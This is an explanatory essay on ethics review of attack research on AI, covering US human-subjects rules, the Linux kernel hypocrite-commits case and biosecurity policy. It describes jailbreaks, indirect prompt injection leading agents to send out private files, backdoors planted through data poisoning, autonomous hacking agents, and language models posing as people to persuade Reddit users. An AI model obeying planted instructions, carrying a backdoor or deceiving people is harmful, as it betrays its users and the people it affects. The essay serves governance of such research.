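# Ethics review of attack research on AI systems, and where it is missing

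## What attack research on AI is and what ethics review does

Attack research on AI, also called adversarial research, deliberately tries to make an AI system fail or break its rules, or builds AI tools for attacking other systems. It continues an old practice in computer security, where people break into systems to learn how to protect them. In both fields, a working attack helps criminals as well as defenders.

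In an ethics review, people other than the researchers examine who a study could harm and decide whether it should go ahead or what has to change. Universities mostly use it to protect people who take part in research, such as patients or survey respondents. In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule governs this kind of review.

Research that attacks a chatbot often involves no human participants. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) ran an already published attack against some of the largest language models. Its ethics statement contains the usual argument that the work requires "no institutional review" because it consists of computational experiments without human subjects. The statement also describes the research as inherently dual-use, meaning that its results can serve both protection and harm. The two claims are compatible, but by this reasoning nobody at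 the university has to look at a study whose results could do damage.

### The main kinds of attack

The best-known attack is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. A jailbreak needs only what the taxonomy calls "query access", the ability to send a model inputs and read the answers, which anyone with an account has.

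Some jailbreaks work only for certain kinds of request, while a universal jailbreak overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found at least one universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model will read later, such as a web page or a shared document, which is called indirect prompt injection. The victim is the person using the model, and the attacker may never interact with the model directly. The attack works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a model can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to a decades-old flaw in databases. The risk is greater when the model is an agent, a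 program that acts towards a goal with little supervision, because a planted sentence can then lead to an action such as sending out private files.

Data poisoning, or tampering with training data, happens before anyone uses the model. An attacker who controls part of the data can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears and then misbehaves in the way the attacker chose. Developers gather training text from all over the internet, which gives outsiders many places to add poisoned text. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute published work with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, which suggested that such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

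In the remaining kind of attack research, AI carries out the attack. Researchers give a language model hacking tools and a target, and see how far it gets in breaking into a computer without human help. Models have improved quickly at this. In late 2023 they completed 9% of the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by the time of its first trends report, half. In 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks leading models can finish alone had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

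These experiments differ in whom they can affect. A jailbreak test runs between the researcher's account and a company's servers. A stranger's AI assistant could read a page with hidden instructions on the open web, and poisoned data on a public site could end up in somebody else's model. If something goes wrong, an attack agent with a network connection could reach any machine on that network.

### Why people do it, and who they are

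The usual defence of attack research is that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone studies them. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) argues in its ethics statement that withholding such findings would be "security through obscurity", which does not stop attackers from finding the flaws themselves. The statement also acknowledges that publishing them gives adversaries a short-term advantage. The size of that advantage depends on what adversaries already have. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a study of one well-known jailbreak, notes that jailbreaks circulate freely in communities devoted to them, so publishing another everyday one gives adversaries little. That argument is weaker for a method that took specialists months to develop.

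Attacks also measure how strong a safeguard is, which nobody can know until someone competent has tried to break it. The AI Security Institute timed its own experts as they looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They still found one in the newer model, but it took about 40 times as much effort. The developer could not have learned this by reading the design documents.

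Universities do much of this work, as do AI companies, which attack their own models before release. Government institutes test models and also develop attacks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Organised testing in which people or programs play the attacker is called red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) covers six such exercises from the early years of chatbots, five at companies and one at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Some teams were chosen experts, others were crowds of paid online workers or visitors to a live event, and in some cases language models carried out the attacks. The crowds had limited time and tended to look for easy failures, so harder problems may have gone untested.

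Feffer and colleagues found that the purpose of red-teaming was often vague and that no standard governed what testers had to disclose. Three of the six exercises they examined led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and one led to the release of a full set of 38,961 attacks.

Some attack researchers work independently of any institution. The creator of the jailbreak in *Blind Compliance*, for example, takes public credit for it and describes the work as jailbreaking research. University ethics boards have no authority over independent researchers, and conferences have none over those who never submit papers to them.

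Even a modest jailbreak can have large consequences. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to switch both off for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic thought the matter minor because the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few simple, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Both models were available again by July 1. Poireault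 (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

### Harm from the experiment and harm from publication

Attack research can do damage at two different times, and the precautions for one do little for the other.

Harm from the experiment happens while the study runs. For example, a wrong setting could let an attack agent move from a laboratory's practice server to a hospital's booking system and crash it, though the hospital never agreed to take part. Researchers can also be harmed, for instance by reading violent or abusive model output for weeks. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which describes an automated attack method, used software to score most of the sensitive output, partly to limit this exposure.

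Publishing an attack can cause harm later, when other people use it. Suppose a team tests a jailbreak in private and hurts nobody, then posts its prompts online. A fraudster copies them and gets a chatbot to write scam letters it would otherwise refuse to write. A reviewer who looked only at the experiment would have found nothing to object to.

Some researchers assess the risks of doing their research separately from the case for publishing it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how several attackers could combine against one machine-learning system, first says that the research posed minimal direct risk because it involved no new data, human subjects or real-world targets. It then argues for publication because such attackers already exist and defenders need to know about them.

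Researchers guard against accidents in their own laboratory far more often than against misuse of what they publish. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) audited papers on AI agents built to attack. In 91% of the papers, researchers protected their own laboratory against accidents caused by the agent, but only 15% of the papers offered concrete measures against malicious people using the published prototype on others. Researchers have to deal with an accident in their own laboratory, but they may never learn of misuse elsewhere.

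### Coordinated disclosure

The standard precaution against harm from publication is coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security. Whoever finds a weakness tells the system's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Ideally, the attack no longer works by the time the public learns of the flaw.

*ContextualJailbreak* follows this pattern and also shares its full database of successful attack prompts only with the companies whose models they affect. Its ethics statement notes that a risk remains, since others can adapt the general idea without the prompts. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* also reached developers before it reached the public and leaves out dangerous details, but it includes many of its prompts so that others can repeat the work.

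The practice assumes that somebody can repair the fault. *Large Language Lobotomy* (2026) describes a way to disable the safety training in publicly downloadable versions of a common type of model. Its ethics statement gives priority to publication on the grounds that the weakness is inherent in the design and the models are already public. This is partly reasonable, because a developer cannot recall copies on other people's computers, so a waiting period would protect few of them. But this also makes publication more dangerous, because no later fix will stop people from using the attack on those copies.

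Researchers also differ over whether there is anything to disclose. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports jailbreaks of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None of the companies was told before publication because, according to the paper, the jailbreaks relied on widely known strategies and exposed no new technical vulnerability. The exact prompts are not public, but other researchers can request them.

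The researchers made different choices about similar material, and every choice may have been right. But in each ethics statement, the researchers are judging their own work. Ethics review is supposed to add a second opinion from someone who does not need the work to be published.

### Five questions for any review body

Whether a second opinion is worth much depends on the body that gives it. Five questions bring out the differences.

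1. What brings a study before the body? It may be the presence of human participants, a source of money, or the submission of a paper. A study without the trigger never arrives, however risky it is.
2. At what stage does the body see it? A committee that first meets a study as a finished manuscript can do nothing about harm from the experiment. One that sees only the plan may not know what the attack will turn out to be, and so has little to go on about harm from publication.
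3. With what expertise does it judge? Someone has to understand whether an attack is new, how easily an outsider could repeat it, and whether anyone can fix the flaw.
4. With what power? A body may be able to stop a study or demand changes. It may only be able to give advice, and a refusal by one body may leave the researchers free to publish elsewhere.
5. Are its decisions public? If they are not, researchers cannot learn from earlier cases and outsiders cannot tell whether the body treats similar studies alike.

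### The example study

A single invented study makes the answers comparable. Its facts are these.

A university research team finds a general jailbreak, a method that works across many categories of forbidden request. The study has no human participants. The team collects no personal data and checks the models' answers itself, and none of its funding is for biology.

The team tests the method on commercial models from several companies, using ordinary paid accounts that any customer can open. It has not asked the companies for permission. The models only return text to the team and have no tools for acting on anyone else's systems. The jailbreak works, but the team has not yet told the companies. It now wants to publish the paper, the attack code, and the prompts.

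Most of this example is realistic. *ADVERSA* tested commercial models from three companies and notified none of them. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* had no human subjects and considered institutional review unnecessary. Neither paper published its working attack prompts, but the hypothetical team wants to release everything, so nearly all the risk in its study comes from publication.

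## Human-subjects review in the United States and the Linux kernel study

At an American university, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews studies on people before they begin. The Common Rule, a federal regulation (45 CFR 46), determines which studies the board must review and what it must check. The Department of Health and Human Services publishes the text as *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

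Boards can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and a federally funded study that needs approval cannot start without it. They must give the researchers written reasons for a refusal but need not publish their decisions. Each board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution, but the rule does not require a computer scientist.

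### Does the study have human subjects?

A study needs review if it is research, the researchers obtain information about a living individual, and no exemption applies.

Section 46.102 defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A paper on a new jailbreak clearly qualifies, because its readers expect to learn something about language models in general. A company that probes its own chatbot only to repair it may not be doing research. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel that advised the department until 2025, made a similar distinction for AI in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). In its view, checking an algorithm that will run only on the data at hand need not count as research, but checking a tool meant for wider use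 does. The rule also excludes some activities, such as journalism and authorised national-security operations, so it may not cover a military red-teaming exercise.

To count as human-subjects research, a study must also involve a living individual. Neither a language model nor the company that runs it is one, so most jailbreak studies do not meet this requirement.

For a study to count as human-subjects research, the researchers must also obtain information about people in one of two ways. The first is through intervention or interaction. Intervention includes manipulating a person's surroundings for research purposes, and interaction includes any communication, even an email. The second is to obtain, use, study, analyse or generate private information that can readily be traced to a person, even if the researchers never contact that person.

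The word "about" limits who counts as a human subject. If a researcher emails a hospital's IT manager to ask what software the servers run, the manager is alive and the email is an interaction, but the answer is about the servers, so the manager is not a human subject. If the researcher asks how often the manager ignores security warnings, the answer is about the manager, who is now a human subject.

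SACHRP considered the example of a researcher who collects photographs of faces from websites to study faces in general, with no interest in anyone in particular, and asked whether the pictures are "about" the people in them. The committee thought that the drafters never meant boards to decide that question separately for identifiable private information, and that doing so would burden everyone for little gain. An earlier version of the advice, which HHS posted in July 2022, stated more directly that people whose identifiable private information goes into AI research should count as human subjects.

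Section 46.104 exempts eight categories of low-risk research on people. Surveys and interviews are exempt if, for example, researchers record the answers without identifying the respondents. Brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree beforehand are usually exempt too, and so is the reuse of personal information that is already public or that researchers record anonymously. For some studies, the exemption requires a limited review by the ethics board, mostly of privacy protections.

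An exempt study and a study without human subjects are legally different, although researchers often use the terms interchangeably. An exempt study has human subjects, but the drafters of the Common Rule judged the risk to them small enough to skip the full procedure. The rule does not cover studies without human subjects at all. The ethics statement in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* was therefore a correct reading of the Common Rule.

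### The long-range-effects clause

Suppose a jailbreak study does come before a board because the team pays volunteers to try the method and interviews them afterwards. Under section 46.111(a)(2), the board has to decide whether the risks to the subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Under the same paragraph, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The paragraph gives a change in public policy as an example.

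The example suggests that the drafters wanted to keep boards from refusing a study, such as one on policing or welfare payments, because some members would not want its findings publicized. That is a sensible protection for research on people. In a study of jailbreaks, however, the clause puts most misuse outside the board's remit, because a fraudster who uses the published prompts is applying knowledge gained in the research.

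One could object that this effect is hardly long-range, since anyone can copy a prompt an hour after it appears. The rule does not define the term. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) discusses it most fully and draws the line by "causal proximity", meaning how directly a harm follows from the research. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. The board should consider whether publication would stigmatise these families, because that is a direct effect. It should not consider whether politicians might read the results and put such families under surveillance, because that harm depends on further events. Misuse of a jailbreak depends on a stranger finding the paper and deciding to commit a crime with it, so most boards would probably treat it like the surveillance. The case is less clear when the researchers publish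 a ready-to-use tool.

The clause also lets a board count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit without counting the damage that knowledge could do. SACHRP criticised this asymmetry in its advice on AI, noting that everyone may bear the risks of such research, just as everyone may share the benefits. A board reviewing a jailbreak paper can therefore give credit for helping defenders but cannot count the help to fraudsters as a harm.

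Deleting the clause would not fix the problem by itself, because the paragraph is about risks to subjects, and the victims of a later fraud never took part in the study.

### Whom the rule binds

The Common Rule applies to human-subjects research that a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, if that department has adopted the rule. Many universities have their own policies that apply the same review to all their research on people, whoever funds it. State law can also extend the federal requirements. Maryland, for example, applies them to human-subjects research in the state regardless of funding.

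A company that tests its own model with its own money therefore usually doesn't need a board's review under this rule, even if it hires hundreds of people to provoke a chatbot full-time. It can choose to set up a board or pay a commercial one. Someone who publishes jailbreaks from home has no institution or board. For these groups, the question of whether a study has human subjects does not come up.

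The rule applies to federally funded research abroad, though a department head may accept foreign procedures that protect people at least as well. Other research abroad follows local rules, and some places have no board that would review a computer science project. Conferences have to allow for this, so the author checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, includes a question about approval by an IRB or a local equivalent.

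Section 46.101(d) gives department heads an underused power to apply some or all of the rule to research it does not otherwise cover. An agency that funds attack research could use this power to send every such project to a review board. The board would then apply criteria written to protect human subjects to a study that has none, so the agency would also need to supply its own criteria.

### What the advisory committee recommended

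In its advice on AI, SACHRP concluded that the rule let through much AI research that was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people concerned. SACHRP was thinking mainly of data about people and hardly considered attacks. The exemption for reusing existing data dates from before researchers could combine huge data sets. Removing names now protects people less than it used to, because someone can identify the person in an anonymous record by matching it against other records.

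The committee urged the department to re-examine what makes information identifiable, as the rule requires at regular intervals, and to define more carefully what counts as private. Many of the harms that concerned the committee fall on groups, for example when a biased system treats everyone in a neighbourhood as a poor risk. Protecting individual subjects does little to prevent such harms. The committee therefore recommended guidance for the department to consider the likely benefits and harms to affected groups when it decides which AI projects to fund.

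That last recommendation could be adapted to attack research. The long-range-effects clause restricts boards but not funders, so a funder can ask, before the work starts, what other people will do with the results. But this would only cover projects that apply for that department's money, and a jailbreak study can need little more than a few paid accounts.

In its paper on non-subjects, SACHRP considered people who could be harmed by a study they never joined. Its examples are mostly medical, such as the family of a vaccine trial volunteer who catch the disease from the volunteer. The committee recommended that boards identify such risks and try to reduce them, but only when they exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. It said boards should consider how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly it follows from the research. It also said boards should rely on the judgment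 of a more expert body, such as a radiation safety committee, where one exists.

If boards had applied this advice to computing, they would have had to consider the hospital whose booking system an escaped attack agent might crash. But the advice covers bystanders only when the research already has human subjects, so no board considers the bystanders of a study without them. For research on data that cannot identify anyone, the committee acknowledged the gap and left the responsibility with sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors.

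The committee's documents are advisory and do not represent official policy, according to HHS's *SACHRP Recommendations*. The committee was terminated on March 31, 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. The federal office that oversees the boards has also shrunk. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says it has about 10 employees, compared with about 40 at full staffing.

The department's current plans run counter to the committee's advice. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS said it was considering revising the Common Rule to exempt more low-risk research and make trivial changes to a study easier to approve. Avi Blizovsky (2026) reported in a Hebrew article in October that the department had not yet published the text of the new exemptions, so nobody can tell which studies would be exempt. A less burdened board might have more time for difficult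 cases, but nothing in the announced plan would give it authority over attack research.

### The Linux kernel study

The best-known failure of this system in computer security involved the Linux kernel, not AI. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone. Thousands of people contribute to it by emailing proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers. These experienced developers check each patch and decide whether to accept it.

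In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an outsider could get a security hole into the Linux kernel by hiding it in a patch that looked helpful. They called such patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a change that enters the code). Their patches fixed a small fault but made a more serious one possible. The researchers sent them to maintainers under false identities, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. Wu and Lu said they planned to point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch by email, and to supply a correct version before anything reached the code.

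The researchers did not ask the maintainers for consent. In a later apology, they explained that maintainers who knew about the experiment would have been on the lookout for the bad patches. This is the usual argument for deceiving people in an experiment, and it is often true. It is also why psychologists who want to deceive their subjects normally need a board's permission.

The experiment was small. The team's final account, quoted by Cook (2021) in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, lists four patches sent between August 9 and August 21, 2020. One of the four was valid because the researchers made a mistake when trying to plant a bug. An article reposted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* counts five patches from two false accounts. The fifth was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account.

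Wu and Lu had not consulted the university's board before sending the patches. They applied only after outsiders objected to the paper's abstract, which appeared online that autumn. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research. In a list of clarifications from December 2020, the researchers attributed this decision to their having studied weaknesses in the patching process, not the behaviour of individuals, and having collected no personal information. They called the board's document an exemption letter, although a study without human subjects needs no exemption. They also conceded that researchers should not decide for themselves whether their work is human-subjects research.

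Four reviewers examined the paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. All four recommended acceptance, two of them weakly, which put the paper in the top 5% of submissions, according to the conference's account quoted in Corbet (2021), *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*. The reviewers valued its explanation of why planting a flaw in an open-source project might be easier than people thought.

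The conflict with the maintainers began in April 2021, when another member of the same research group sent a new batch of poor patches. These came from a bug-finding tool and were unrelated to the experiment, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, thought they were part of it. He asked the community to refuse all patches from the University of Minnesota and began to remove those it had already accepted. HotHardware puts the university's contributions since 2018 at nearly 400 patches, and volunteers had to recheck them all.

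The university's computer science department suspended this line of research on April 21. Two days later the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, wrote to the university to ask for a complete account of the flawed patches and the withdrawal of the paper. The researchers published an apology on April 24 and withdrew the paper shortly afterwards. They said they withdrew it because they should have worked with the kernel community from the start and did not want the paper to become a model for others. IEEE S&P (2021) confirmed the withdrawal in a statement on May 6 and outlined changes to its procedures, including an ethics committee for submitted papers.

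The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, finished its review on May 5. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the mainline kernel, the version from which all others derive. *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, on the news site LWN, lists the group's recommendations, including an internal check on patches before submission and a guide to good practice for researchers. The research team apologised again for the extra work and called its project "inappropriately designed" in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). Cook, a kernel developer, thanked the researchers for the apology and for the genuine fixes they had sent over the years.

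The university's board could reasonably have decided either way on whether the study was human-subjects research. The maintainers were living individuals, and the researchers interacted with them, as the rule defines interaction, by writing to them under false names and receiving their replies. It is an open question whether those replies were information about the maintainers. Wu and Lu argued that they were studying a process rather than the people in it. But the process consisted of a few identifiable people reading email, and whether a particular maintainer overlooks a planted flaw is information about how well that person did the job.

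But once the board found that the study had no human subjects, it had no further reason to consider whether the study could hurt anyone. The maintainers lost time and felt used, and honest contributors at the same university had their work treated with suspicion. If a flawed patch had made it into the kernel, people who had never heard of the project would have run insecure machines.

If the board had found that the maintainers were human subjects, the study might still have gone ahead, though critics of the board tend to assume otherwise. The exemption for harmless experiments could not have applied, because the maintainers had not agreed to any deception, so the researchers would have needed approval beforehand. The board might have let them proceed without consent, which the rule permits for minimal-risk studies that would otherwise be impracticable. But it would have had to ask what would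 happen if a maintainer accepted a patch and the warning arrived late. It might also have suggested getting the agreement of a few senior kernel developers who would not handle the patches. Security testers at companies routinely work this way, with someone in charge who knows about the test.

Attack research on AI can raise the same difficulty. Suppose researchers plant a hidden instruction on a public web page and record which AI assistants follow it. Some of the assistants' owners may lose a file or have a message sent in their name, even though the researchers would say they are studying the assistants. A board that looks only at whether the data are "about" the owners can repeat the Minnesota decision in good faith.

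### Where the rule does reach attack research

Some attack research clearly involves human subjects, most often because people carry out the attacks. Red teamers who test a model for violent or sexual content have to read what it produces, much as content moderators at social media companies read similar material. Red teamers also have to invent the requests, which means thinking like someone who wants to groom a child or torment a former partner.

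If a university team recruits volunteers to look for jailbreaks and studies the volunteers themselves, for instance to learn who finds the most or how the work affects their mood, the volunteers are human subjects. The exemption for harmless experiments probably won't apply, because it requires that the researchers have no reason to expect subjects to find the task offensive or embarrassing. The board can then insist on protections. Volunteers should know beforehand what kind of material to expect, and should be free to refuse particular topics or to stop without losing their pay. Shorter sessions and access to a counsellor would also help.

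If the same team hires the same people as contractors and analyses only the model's answers, the data are about the model. The contractors may then no longer count as subjects, and the board may never hear of the study, even though the contractors read the same material. This is a poor way to decide who gets protection. SACHRP recommended that boards watch for risks to research staff and involve whichever institutional office can deal with them, but again, a board can do this only if the study is already before it for some other reason.

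The rule applies even less to company red teams. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, paid online workers depended for protection on their contracts and the goodwill of whoever ran the exercise. Employment law may help staff, but it often gives less protection to people who do hourly tasks through a website. Even when software does some of the reading, as in *ContextualJailbreak*, someone still has to check whether its judgments are correct.

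Records of real conversations can also bring a study under the rule. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, so a team that searches identifiable logs for successful jailbreaks is using private information about living individuals, even if it never contacts them. If the logs are already public, or the team records nothing that identifies anyone, the study is probably exempt. SACHRP's doubts about anonymous data are especially relevant here, since people can reveal who they are in a conversation without typing their names.

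Some attacks can also make a model repeat passages from its training data, which may include personal information such as names, addresses or private messages. Since the 2018 revision, the definition of a human subject has included people about whom researchers "generate" identifiable private information, so a team that expects such output should consult its review board before it begins. This is easy to overlook in a project that looks like pure software testing.

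Studies that deceive people can also require review. To find out how dangerous AI-written scam emails are, researchers may send some to real people and count the clicks, which makes the recipients human subjects. Unless the recipients have agreed in advance to be misled, the exemption for harmless experiments does not apply, and the board must decide whether the study can go ahead without their full consent. The rule works well here because the people at risk are also the people whose behaviour the researchers measure.

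Review does not guarantee a good outcome, as an experiment at the University of Zurich showed. From late 2024 into early 2025, researchers there used language models to write comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Members did not know they were arguing with a machine. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experiences, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, and some comments were tailored to personal details that another model had guessed from a user's earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and members were furious when the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

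The Common Rule did not apply in Zurich, but a university ethics committee reviewed the project before it began. The committee found the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers ran the experiment without following this advice, and later switched to personalised comments without consulting the committee again. The committee could not stop them because, under the university's rules at the time, its opinion was only a recommendation.

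An American board would have had the authority to refuse the study, and the Common Rule requires researchers to report changes to an approved study before making them. That is a real difference on paper, but a board learns of changes only if the researchers report them, and it rarely watches an experiment while it runs. After the scandal, the university reprimanded the lead researcher and announced stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish, but the forum's members had already been arguing with invented people for months.

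### Whether boards should look further

One remedy is to let boards consider everyone a study could hurt. Universities would not have to build anything new, and boards can already stop a study before it starts. SACHRP observed that many boards routinely consider bystanders without a clear mandate, and that the regulations do not forbid it.

The main objection is that boards lack the technical knowledge to judge a jailbreak. Members trained in medicine, psychology or law cannot make up for that by reading the application carefully. A board may invite outside experts, but under section 46.107 they cannot vote. During the Linux dispute, people in computer security raised the same worry about boards with little experience of their field. An uninformed board could reject harmless work because the word "attack" alarms its members, or approve dangerous work because the researchers sound confident.

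Researchers also complain of overreach. SACHRP acknowledged that universities tend to give their boards every problem with an ethical side, from conflicts of interest to privacy law, and that this "mission creep" takes time away from protecting subjects. Delay is a particular problem in research on AI models, because companies replace them every few months. A team that waits half a term for approval may end up testing a model nobody uses any more. A board free to weigh the social consequences of knowledge could also block research for political reasons, which the long-range-effects clause is meant to prevent.

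These objections are much stronger against reviewing publication than against reviewing the experiment. A board needs no deep knowledge of software to ask whether an experiment will touch systems or people outside the laboratory, whether the people affected have agreed, and what happens if something goes wrong. It could have asked all of this about the Linux patches. Restricting the questions to foreseeable and more than minimal risks, as SACHRP proposed, would spare the many studies that run entirely on the researchers' own machines. The criteria for sending a study to the board would still have to change, because researchers with no human subjects currently have no reason to apply.

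Review boards are poorly suited to dealing with harm from publication, even with better advice. They examine a plan, but the team makes the important decision about what to release, and when, at the end of the project. A board could in theory ask the researchers to come back before they publish, but its members have no training to judge a technical paper. SACHRP's preference for relying on specialised committees makes more sense here. Biologists have biosafety committees for hazardous organisms, but a university would usually have to set up a similar committee for attacks on AI.

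### The example study before a board

The invented jailbreak study is research under the Common Rule, but it has no human subjects, because the models are not living individuals and the team collects no information about anyone. It therefore needs no exemption, and this would be true even if a federal agency had paid for it. Using commercial accounts without the companies' permission may break their terms of service, but it does not make the companies human subjects.

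If the researchers write to their board anyway, they will probably get a short letter confirming that the study does not need review. They may mention this letter in the paper's ethics statement, where some readers will mistake it for approval. The board will not have judged whether the companies should hear about the jailbreak first, or whether the team should release the code and prompts.

If the team paid volunteers to try out the jailbreak and collected information about them, the study would go before the board. The board could ask how the team warns the volunteers about disturbing output and protects their privacy, and it could hold up the project until the answers were satisfactory. But it would have no grounds to object if the team then published every working prompt on the day the paper came out.

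## The US policy on high-risk life sciences research and computer-only work

A biologist who alters a flu virus to learn what makes it spread may need no volunteers, so an IRB would have no reason to review the project. But the virus could escape from the laboratory, and the paper could teach other people how to make it. US federal agencies therefore built a separate review system for such work. It covers what others might do with the knowledge, a question that IRBs should set aside under the Common Rule.

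### From the first dual-use policies to the 2025 order

*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the system back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The report recommended review of "experiments of concern". A federal policy followed in 2012, and a companion policy for research institutions in 2014. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, applied the companion policy to its grants and gave institutions until September 2015 to set up a standing committee to identify and assess risky projects. Guidance in 2017 added a review for work that makes potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous.

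The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged earlier rules. It defined dual-use research of concern as life sciences research that experts can reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products "that could be misapplied to do harm with no, or only minor, modification". An experiment fell into the policy's main category if it used a listed pathogen or toxin, was likely to produce one of nine outcomes (such as easier transmission), and met that definition. The institution then had to weigh the risks against the benefits and write a plan for conducting and communicating the work. The experiment could not start until the funder approved the plan, so reviewers had to consider accidents and publication beforehand.

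The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for the policy to be revised or replaced and for a halt to "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new properties, and most are routine. The order targeted those that make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. According to NIH rules issued that June, which the University of Maine quotes in a notice to its researchers, NIH would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. An article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that 40 projects were on hold as a result, about half of them on tuberculosis.

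### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20 and was released on July 28. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research but does not make the research a crime.

The policy defines life sciences research very broadly, as research on "living organisms, viruses, or their products", in every discipline and by every method of biology, including bioinformatics. The ban is narrower. It applies only to research with a biological agent, which means a harmful microbe, a toxin or a harmful component of one. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

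1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
3. making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more contagious or easier to disperse
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
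7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or large losses to agriculture.

The outcomes are similar to those in the 2024 policy, but they now apply to any pathogen. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on possible consequences. A dangerous experiment could go ahead under the 2024 policy if its benefits justified the risks, but now it cannot get federal money at all. However, a footnote restores some of the old weighing by instructing assessors to consider possible medical countermeasures.

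The policy has a category below the ban, called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, for work that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes. Agencies may fund this work after a review to make sure the project stays outside the ban. Funding therefore depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" and a potential result, but the policy never defines "substantial risk".

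### Who assesses a project

The scientist who leads a project makes the first assessment. Anyone applying for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous. If it may be, the scientist analyses the risks and benefits with a committee at the institution that has at least five members who know the relevant biology. An official at the institution certifies every application, and the funding agency checks the statements again.

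If the agency still wants to fund a potentially dangerous project, it sends the file to a single national review body, which should answer within 90 days. The body makes a recommendation, and the agency decides. The policy describes the body as an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. Its members must cover fields from microbiology to law enforcement and cybersecurity. The policy doesn't name AI as one of these fields, though the body may add others. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which is more than the Common Rule requires of ethics boards.

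The body may also audit up to a quarter of all negative statements each year, because the procedure otherwise depends on scientists recognising their own work as dangerous. If a funded project unexpectedly turns into banned research, the scientist must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding and its eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Funding agreements must make compliance a condition for payment under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to sue people who obtain its money by deception.

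An institution that receives any federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report dangerous projects every year. Institutions without such funding are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require new legislation.

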